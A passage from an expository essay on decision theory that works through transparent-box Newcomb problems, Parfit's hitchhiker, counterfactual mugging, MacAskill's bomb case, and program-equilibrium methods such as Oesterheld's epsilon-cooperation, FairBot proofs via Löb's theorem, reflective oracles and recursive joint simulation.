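| What the copy sees | Credence in being the copy, on seeing a full box | Simulation-aware CDT's advice on seeing a full box |
|---|---|---|
| A full box | 1/2 for an agent that expects to take one box | Take one box |
| A full or an empty box, chosen by a coin toss | 1/3 for an agent that expects to take one box whatever it sees | Take one box |
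| An empty box | 0 | Take both boxes |

In the last case, an agent that sees an empty box should take only that box, since it may be the copy. The original then finds the million, knows that it is the original, and takes both boxes for $1,001,000. This predictor has found out what the agent does when the box is empty, which isn't what the predictor in Drescher's problem has to predict.

A predictor might also run two copies of the agent, show a full box to one and an empty box to the other, and fill the real box only if both leave the thousand dollars. An agent that expects to always take both boxes then has no reason to change, because neither copy alone can get the box filled. Two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, even though always taking one box would earn the agent nearly a million dollars more.

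### The driver in the desert

Parfit's hitchhiker is an everyday form of the transparent-box problem. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying. If it foresees this in the desert, it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave it there. An FDT agent gets the lift and pays. The structure is the same as before, with the rescue replacing the million and the fare replacing the thousand. Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the vivid image of death in the desert, or the thought of betraying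 someone who saved your life, may explain the difference. They conclude that intuitions about such cases deserve little trust.

Simulation-aware CDT is less helpful here. A driver who reads faces doesn't simulate the passenger's arrival in the city, so a passenger who has arrived can be sure of not being a simulated copy. The theory recommends paying only if the passenger's credence in being a copy exceeds 0.1%. That credence is plausible for a program whose driver can run it, but hardly for a human in an ordinary car.

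### A coin that has already landed

An agent that leaves the thousand dollars in a transparent box still gets a million, but an agent that keeps to its policy in counterfactual mugging gets nothing. In the original version, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a fair coin has landed tails and the predictor asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay after tails.

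Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ · $10,000 − ½ · $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying neither causes anything good nor is evidence of anything good, so CDT and EDT agents that are certain they are the original keep their money. Nesov closes off the usual ways round this. The agent didn't know about the offer before the toss and so couldn't have bound itself. It will never meet the predictor again. He even makes the coin deterministic, so that if physics produces many branching worlds, somebody collects the $10,000 in almost none of them.

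FDT recommends paying because the output of the agent's decision function for the request also determines what the predictor does after heads. The agent still takes the heads case into account after learning that it didn't happen.

Simulation-aware CDT can reach the same answer differently. Suppose that after heads the predictor runs a copy of the agent, tells it that the coin landed tails, and asks it for $100. If the copy pays, the original gets $10,000. One instance hears the request whichever way the coin lands, so a thirder gives even odds to being the copy after heads and the original after tails. Paying gains the original $10,000 if the agent is the copy and loses $100 if it is the original, so paying is worth ½ · $10,000 − ½ · $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. A halfer who also counts the original after heads, which hears no request, has credence 1/3 in being the copy. The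 halfer also pays, because paying is then worth about $3,267.

The predictor might instead run the copy after either result, although it needs the answer only after heads. Three instances then hear the request, and the thirder gives each a probability of 1/3. Paying is worth ⅓ · $10,000 − ⅓ · $100 = $3,300 to each. Multiplying this by 1.5, the expected number of instances that hear the request, again gives $4,950.

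The agreement disappears if no copy hears the request. The predictor might prove from the agent's program that the agent would pay, or it might ask the copy a hypothetical question about tails instead of telling it that the coin landed tails. In either case, only the original hears a real request, and only after tails. An agent that knows this and hears the request gives no credence to being the copy, so by causal standards paying loses $100, even though the policy of paying is still worth $4,950 in advance. A thirder that doesn't know the predictor's method should pay if its credence that the predictor showed a copy the same request is above 1%.

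Nesov's description weakens the causal agent's argument for paying, because it stipulates that the predictor is absolutely honest. A predictor that tells a copy "the coin landed tails" after heads is saying something false. If its honesty extends to simulations, nobody who hears the request can be that copy. The causal argument therefore requires a predictor that would deceive its own simulations.

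One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* offered a more familiar case. While you are out, a neighbour spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. The ticket loses, and he asks for his money back. Most people would feel they should pay. But other commenters pointed out that his friendship and future favours are worth something, and that he might well have handed over the prize without predicting whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. The intuition that you owe him the money is therefore weak evidence about Nesov's case, where neither consideration applies.

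### A bomb in the box

The most disputed case of this kind comes from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty but costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and if you take Left you will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you. She put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and left the box empty if it took Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

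CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100 if the agent is certain it is the original. On MacAskill's reading, FDT recommends taking Left. If the agent's function output "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, and the predictor would almost certainly have planted no bomb. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Left costs nothing except in one case in 10²⁴, when the agent burns to death, while taking Right always costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless the agent would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid that death.

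MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act, you should choose the act with the highest payoff. You can see the bomb, so you know what each act would bring. He thinks FDT's advice here is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends in the cases their critics use against them. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defence of the theory, observes that much of the criticism of FDT centres on supposedly implausible recommendations like this one.

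Demski answers that FDT evaluates a choice by the probabilities that define the problem, including the predictor's error rate. On this view, someone who takes Left and gets the bomb is like a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, and the loss doesn't show that the bet was foolish. Another commenter, who works at MIRI, compares MacAskill's argument to calling people fools for boarding a plane that went on to crash. But the agent knows about the bomb before choosing, while the passengers didn't know their plane would crash. The comparison supports FDT only if we already accept that the agent should choose as it would have chosen before looking.

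One commenter suspects that tiny probabilities of horrible deaths distort people's judgement, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor also errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left now looks less outrageous, though an agent that sees the fine in Left still knows that taking Left will cost it $1,000 and taking Right would cost only $100.

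Another commenter says that you are more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than to be facing a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. Suppose you value avoiding such a death at $1 billion, and you think there is more than one chance in ten million that the predictor plants bombs regardless of what people would do. A policy of taking Left then costs over $100 on average, so FDT also recommends Right. A real person who followed FDT would therefore be unlikely to take the bomb. MacAskill's objection still holds in principle, because he can stipulate that you are certain of the set-up.

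### If the copy also sees the bomb

MacAskill says that the predictor ran a simulation of the agent, but he doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. A commenter pointed out that this detail changes the problem. If the simulated agent sees no bomb in Left, it takes Left, which is free and safe. The predictor then plants a bomb only by mistake. If the real agent sees a bomb, it knows that this is one of those rare mistakes and that its response to a bomb had no influence on the prediction. It should take Right, which updateless decision theory also recommends, so the theory doesn't conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs in this version.

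In the hard version, the copy also sees a bomb and reads the note. For simulation-aware CDT, we again assume that the copy cares about the original and that the simulation ends painlessly as soon as the copy has chosen. The original takes Left if it finds no bomb there.

Suppose the agent expects to take Right when it sees a bomb. The copy takes Right, the predictor plants a real bomb, and the original sees it. Both see a bomb, so the agent gives even odds to being either one. If it is the copy, switching to Left would save the original $100. If it is the original, switching would kill it. The agent should stay with Right if burning to death is worse than losing $200, so avoiding the bomb is ratifiable.

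Now suppose the agent expects to take Left. The copy takes Left, the predictor plants no bomb, and the original almost never sees one. An agent that sees a bomb can therefore be almost certain that it is the copy. If it switched to Right, the predictor would plant a real bomb, and the original, still following the policy of taking Left, would burn. So the agent should stay with Left even when it sees a bomb, which makes that choice ratifiable too.

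With transparent boxes, an agent that expected to take both boxes had a reason to switch. Here, an agent that expects to follow either policy has no reason to switch, because the danger comes from the copy and the original acting differently. Taking Left remains ratifiable however bad the death would be, even above $10²⁶, where Right is the better policy in advance. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policies CDT can endorse include the one that is best in advance. But there may be others, and in this case simulation-aware CDT doesn't choose between them, so what the agent does depends on what it already expects to do.

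If the copy doesn't care about the original, only Right is ratifiable. The commenter who raised the question of what the copy sees thinks this may explain MacAskill's intuition. A selfish person who sees the bomb can reason that her choice doesn't matter to her if she is a simulation, and that Left will kill her if she is real. Someone replied that even this person, before opening her eyes, would want to commit herself to taking Left. The first commenter agreed, but didn't see how to fault her for taking Right if she had made no such commitment, unless such selfish values are themselves a mistake.

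### Keeping to a policy that cannot pay

Like Gauthier and Meacham, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent that hasn't bound itself should still act as it would have bound itself to act. MacAskill prefers a "global" version of CDT, which evaluates acts and characters separately. It may then be right to be the sort of person who pays the driver in the desert case, but still wrong to pay on arrival. MacAskill accepts this split, but Demski doesn't, because he thinks the best way of deciding should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts.

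MacAskill also argues that judging choices by earlier probabilities makes an agent ignore what it has learned. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities avocado was the better choice, but you should obviously order hummus. Demski replies that a policy can respond to information. "Order whichever turns out to taste better" does better by the earlier probabilities than "always order avocado", so an updateless agent orders hummus. An updateless agent and an agent that updates choose differently only when the response to one observation affects what happens in other cases.

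This answers the objection that such an agent ignores evidence, but it doesn't settle which earlier probabilities the agent should use. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a second predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If the agent had probability n of meeting the second predictor and 1 − n of meeting the first, paying is the better policy only if (1 − n) · $4,950 exceeds n · $10,000, which requires n to be below about 33%. Someone who learned about the game only after the toss had no earlier estimate of n, so they have to reconstruct what it would have been, and different reconstructions can lead to different choices.

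Agents who refuse to keep to such policies can also miss out on money. The commenter from MIRI describes a predictor that offers a two-to-one bet on a fair coin. A loser can decline to pay, but the predictor pays a winner only if it expects that they would have paid after losing. Someone who would pay gains an average of 50 cents per dollar staked. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs never pays after a loss, so the predictor never pays them after a win, and they gain nothing from the bet.

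The argument for paying is stronger if the agent is sure to benefit. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid after the other result. People who pay after either result gain $9,900, and people who refuse gain nothing. But an EDT agent can update on the result and still pay here, because paying after tails is good evidence that it would have paid after heads. The case is closer to Newcomb's problem than to Nesov's, where a person who pays after tails is certain to end up $100 poorer than one who refuses.

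The same difference separates the driver and the transparent boxes from Nesov's coin and the bomb. In the first two cases, the agent pays for a benefit it has actually received. The passenger who pays has already been rescued, and the agent that leaves the thousand has a million in front of it. An agent could pay in these cases and refuse in the others, where nobody received the benefit. But before the coin was tossed, such an agent would still pay up to $4,950 to become one that pays after tails.

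## When the agent can simulate the predictor

An agent that has the predictor's program and enough computing power can run the program to learn the prediction without looking into the box. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses this case, called Agent Simulates Predictor, as one in which more computing power seems to hurt the agent.

Suppose the predictor has the agent's program but too little time to finish running it, so it has to predict the choice by reasoning about the program. It fills the opaque box if it concludes that the agent will take only that box. The agent is much faster and can run the predictor completely before choosing.

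A plain CDT agent takes both boxes whatever the result of its simulation. For an EDT agent, simulating the predictor is like seeing inside the opaque box, so it takes both boxes too. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything. It only needs to know that the agent will take both boxes whether it finds the opaque box full or empty. An EDT agent fast enough to simulate the predictor therefore gets $1,000, while a slower one would have got $1,000,000.

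Before the forecast, the fast agent would pay up to $999,000 to become slower, much as it would pay for a blindfold in front of transparent boxes. If it could choose whether to run the predictor, it would decline, because running it would be evidence that the box was empty. But an agent that automatically works out everything that follows from its beliefs cannot make that choice. Philosophers and economists often idealise rational agents this way, and in this problem such an agent does worse than one with limited reasoning ability.

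Simulation-aware CDT doesn't help, because this predictor doesn't run a copy that the agent could be. Updateless theories also have difficulty, because an updateless agent sets aside what it has observed, but the forecast follows mathematically from two programs it knew from the start. If the agent treats the forecast as a fixed mathematical fact, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. FDT recommends one box only if the agent supposes that the predictor's output would change with its own, even after calculating the predictor's output. This requires reasoning about what a fixed program would otherwise have done, which is an unsolved problem.

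The agent could instead treat the result of its simulation like an observation, and choose in advance how to respond to each result. It then has four deterministic policies:

| What the agent does after learning the forecast | Forecasts that would be correct | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box either way | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes either way | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Does what the predictor forecast | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
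| Does the opposite | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

If the predictor is accurate, the first policy is the only one that guarantees the million. An agent with this policy knows as much about the box as the others do, so the knowledge alone does no harm. An agent loses money only if the predictor can foresee that the agent will use the knowledge to take both boxes. The last policy shows that no predictor can be right about every agent that can simulate it.

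### When each side simulates the other

Now suppose the predictor is also fast and tries to forecast the choice by running the agent. The agent's program runs the predictor, which runs the agent, and so on without end. More speed doesn't help, because if each waits for a full run of the other, each must take longer than the other, which is impossible if they ever finish.

Even if the calculation could finish, it might have no consistent answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. If the first plays heads, the second foresees this and plays tails. But then the first would have foreseen that and played tails too.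 No pair of definite choices is stable. Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that a machine could predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

Researchers have mostly studied ways out of this regress in program games. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then acts on the player's behalf. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Choosing a program is like an agent choosing a decision rule before the scan, except that the other side is now choosing too.

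The usual example is a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Each player gets 3 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Several people independently proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by changing it. But if one of them adds a stray space to the code, both programs defect.

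### Cooperating outright with a small probability

A less fragile program would run the other program and copy what it does, but two programs of this kind would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

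Suppose two such programs meet, and let L be the expected number of nested runs, counting the first. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another program that is in the same position. So

L = 1 + (1 − ε) · L,

which gives L = 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, a program needs 100 runs on average to reach its choice. The chain ends with probability 1, the last run cooperates outright, and every earlier run copies the one after it. Both programs therefore always cooperate.

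Could a player do better with another program? Against one that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only with probability ε, so the defector gets

5ε + 1 · (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

If ε is below 1/2, this is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. But a rival program that cooperates at random with probability q might still do better than one that always cooperates. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε) · q, and the rival gets (4 − q) · c + 1 − q on average. At ε = 0.4 and q = 5/6, the rival gets about 3.02, slightly more than it would get by always cooperating. Always cooperating is the rival's best policy only if ε is at most 1/3.

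The rival reaches the same limit if it is a simulation-aware CDT agent that uses thirding and cares about the real payoff even when it is a simulation. Such a causal agent can cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma because it may be in the simulation that determines its opponent's move. On average, there are 1 − ε simulated runs of the rival for every real one. Suppose the rival expects to cooperate and considers defecting this once. If this run is real, defecting gains it 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If this run is simulated, defecting makes Oesterheld's program defect against the real rival, which then gets 0 instead of 3. Cooperating is therefore best if 3 · (1 − ε) is at least 2, so ε must be at most 1/3.

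Oesterheld's program follows a fixed instruction and does not evaluate itself in this way. Only the players who submit programs compare the alternatives. The result shows that neither player would want to replace the program beforehand, but not that an agent would follow the instruction if it could reconsider. A plain CDT agent that had just seen its simulated opponent cooperate, and was certain that it was not in a simulation itself, would defect. The result also assumes that a rival can't tell a simulated run from the real one, and that the two runs use independent random numbers.

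A player may also want to replace the program if the opponent cooperates unconditionally. Oesterheld's program then gets 3 but could get 5 by defecting. In *49*, a podcast episode by Filan (2026), Oesterheld says it isn't obvious how bad this is. The other player might have chosen at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. If so, a program facing the unconditional cooperator might be inside the second program's test, and it could lose the other player's cooperation by defecting.

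Filan objects that the method wastes computation when ε is small, because two programs may simulate each other many times before cooperating. Oesterheld replies that a program that recognised this situation could draw the number of nested simulations at random without running them.

The method works less well with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. This is more than one for any ε below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply without end. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this but may not reveal whom to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which a program's simulation shows one opponent defecting, but not whether that opponent defected first or was punishing the third player.

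Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. A program can then simulate everyone at every earlier level and still finish. With shared randomness, such programs can sustain any outcome that the players could reach together and that gives each player more than the others could limit it to. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't sustain every outcome that programs comparing source code can. Which outcomes simulation-based programs can sustain in that case is still an open question.

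### Cooperating by proof

A program can also forecast its opponent's choice without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

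When two FairBots meet, each looks for a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, even though mutual defection might seem equally consistent. By this theorem, if a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove that conditional for every statement, though one might expect it to.

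Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The proof, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, goes as follows:

1. If A is provable, B is true, because the second FairBot would find the proof and cooperate. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true.
3. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
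4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so both cooperate.

This argument doesn't require the two programs to be identical. They can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different proof systems. Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the argument still works if each program checks all proofs up to a sufficient length. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have had a computer check the result.

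What the programs try to prove matters. If each FairBot instead searched for a proof that its opponent would defect, and defected if it found one, the same argument would make both defect. The same is true of a predictor that the agent can run. Suppose the agent's policy is to do whatever the predictor forecasts, as in the third row of the table above. One predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. A proof would make the agent take one box, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof, and the agent gets the million. Another predictor leaves the box empty only if it finds a proof that the agent will take both. By the same reasoning it finds one, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that simply takes one box whatever the forecast gets the million from both. (This assumes that the predictors can check long enough proofs and that the agent can run the whole search.)

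Proof-based cooperation doesn't depend on self-locating credence, since neither program runs the other. It also lets two agents rely on each other while each knows that the other is reasoning about it. But a player who expected to face an unconditional cooperator would still replace FairBot, which cooperates with that opponent and gets 3 when it could get more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore offer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, in a stronger system, that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits the unconditional cooperator. They also looked for a useful way to define the best possible program of this kind, but found obstacles to each natural definition.

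The approach assumes that programs have each other's code and that the code is simple enough to prove things about. Cooper and colleagues note that proving things about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, though a program could still simulate one. Players don't all need to choose the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. The proof is easy against Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies the move it sees in its simulation, so both programs cooperate.

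### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano end the regress by giving every program access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. An oracle that could only tell whether ordinary programs halt couldn't in general predict programs that consult it. A program can ask the reflective oracle whether the probability that a particular program outputs 1 is greater than a given number. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

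Allowing the oracle to randomise removes the contradictions. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of the oracle's answer. Neither "yes" nor "no" can be a reliable answer. But if the oracle says "yes" half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2. Similarly, an agent that always does the opposite of what its predictor forecasts is no longer a paradox, because the predictor forecasts each choice half the time.

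Fallenstein and colleagues use such an oracle to build CDT agents that treat other agents as an ordinary part of their environment. An agent can choose between two acts with a single query to the oracle, about a machine built to output 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when the second act is better. They prove that when such agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing only its own choice. In Matching Pennies, each agent plays heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues compare this to ratifiability, since an agent that expects to choose heads or tails with equal probability has no reason to prefer either.

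This shows that an agent can consistently reason about other agents that are reasoning about it, and that CDT can be stable at the moment of choice. It doesn't resolve the conflict between what CDT recommends at that moment and what it recommends before the scan. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent with a reflective oracle still takes both boxes, and the predictor uses its own oracle to forecast this and leaves the opaque box empty. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents defect because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

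Programs with other instructions can use the oracle to cooperate. If each program cooperates with the same probability as the other, any probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and the outcome depends on which oracle the programs share. If each instead cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise matches the other, the probability x of cooperation must satisfy x = ε + (1 − ε) · x, and the only solution is x = 1. The small chance of cooperating outright in Oesterheld's program therefore ends the regress and makes cooperation the only consistent result.

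The main assumption is that the oracle exists and that everyone consults the same one. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles are mathematically possible, but their general proof doesn't provide a program that could act as one. For certain finite sets of questions, finding suitable answers amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game. Since a game may have several equilibria, different oracles can lead the same agents to different outcomes.

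### Simulating the whole game together

The players could watch a joint simulation instead of simulating each other. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with a device that runs one simulation of both players in a prisoner's dilemma and shows it to the real players before they choose. Players who have watched a simulation know that they are real and that their choices can no longer influence each other, so they defect.

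In the recursive version, the players in every simulation, including nested ones, have the same device as the real players. Each time, the device runs a further simulation with probability d. Otherwise it runs none, and the players must choose immediately. Before choosing, players see the results of all the simulations nested inside their own situation. Only the real players' choices determine the payoffs, and every instance of a player wants the real one to do well.

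The main theorem of Kovarik and colleagues is that, for any game and any d below 1, this setup is strategically equivalent to playing the game infinitely many times, with each round counting d times as much as the one before. The same strategies give each player the same expected payoff in both. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and each level above it to the next round. The real choice comes after exactly t simulations with probability (1 − d) · dᵗ, which is also the weight of round t + 1 in the repeated game.

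Known results about repeated games therefore carry over. Suppose d = 0.99 and both players cooperate as long as they have seen only cooperation, and defect otherwise. A player that has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. Defecting earns 5 if the player is real. Otherwise, the players at the next level up see the defection and defect in turn, and the real players end up with 1 each. Defecting therefore earns 0.01 · 5 + 0.99 · 1 = 1.04 on average, while cooperating earns 3. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable as long as the device refuses at most half the time.

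The players don't have to settle how to assign self-locating credences. When a player chooses, it knows how many simulations ran below it, and only one level has that number below it. No two instances of the same player are therefore in the same position, so thirding and double halfing both assign probability (1 − d) · dⁿ to being n levels below reality. Kovarik and colleagues add that the players don't have to agree about Newcomb's problem either. A player has a causal reason to cooperate, because players at the levels above may see what it does.

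But the theorem also preserves the bad outcomes of repeated games. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and one player may be able to force the other to accept an unfair arrangement, such as letting it defect unpunished every tenth round. Cooperation also depends on the players not knowing which level is real. If the device always ran exactly three simulations, players who had seen three would know they were real and defect, and the simulations would make no difference.

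Kovarik and colleagues think that some existing programs could meet this condition. In their example, Alice and Bob each want to give more to a charity if the other does too. Each gives a trusted third party, Cecile, a program that reads the results of earlier simulations and returns an amount up to $100,000. Cecile runs the recursive simulation on her own computer and donates whatever the top-level programs return. If her computer is secure, neither program can detect whether she will donate the amount it returns. If the programs had to make the donations from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to simulate the banks as well.
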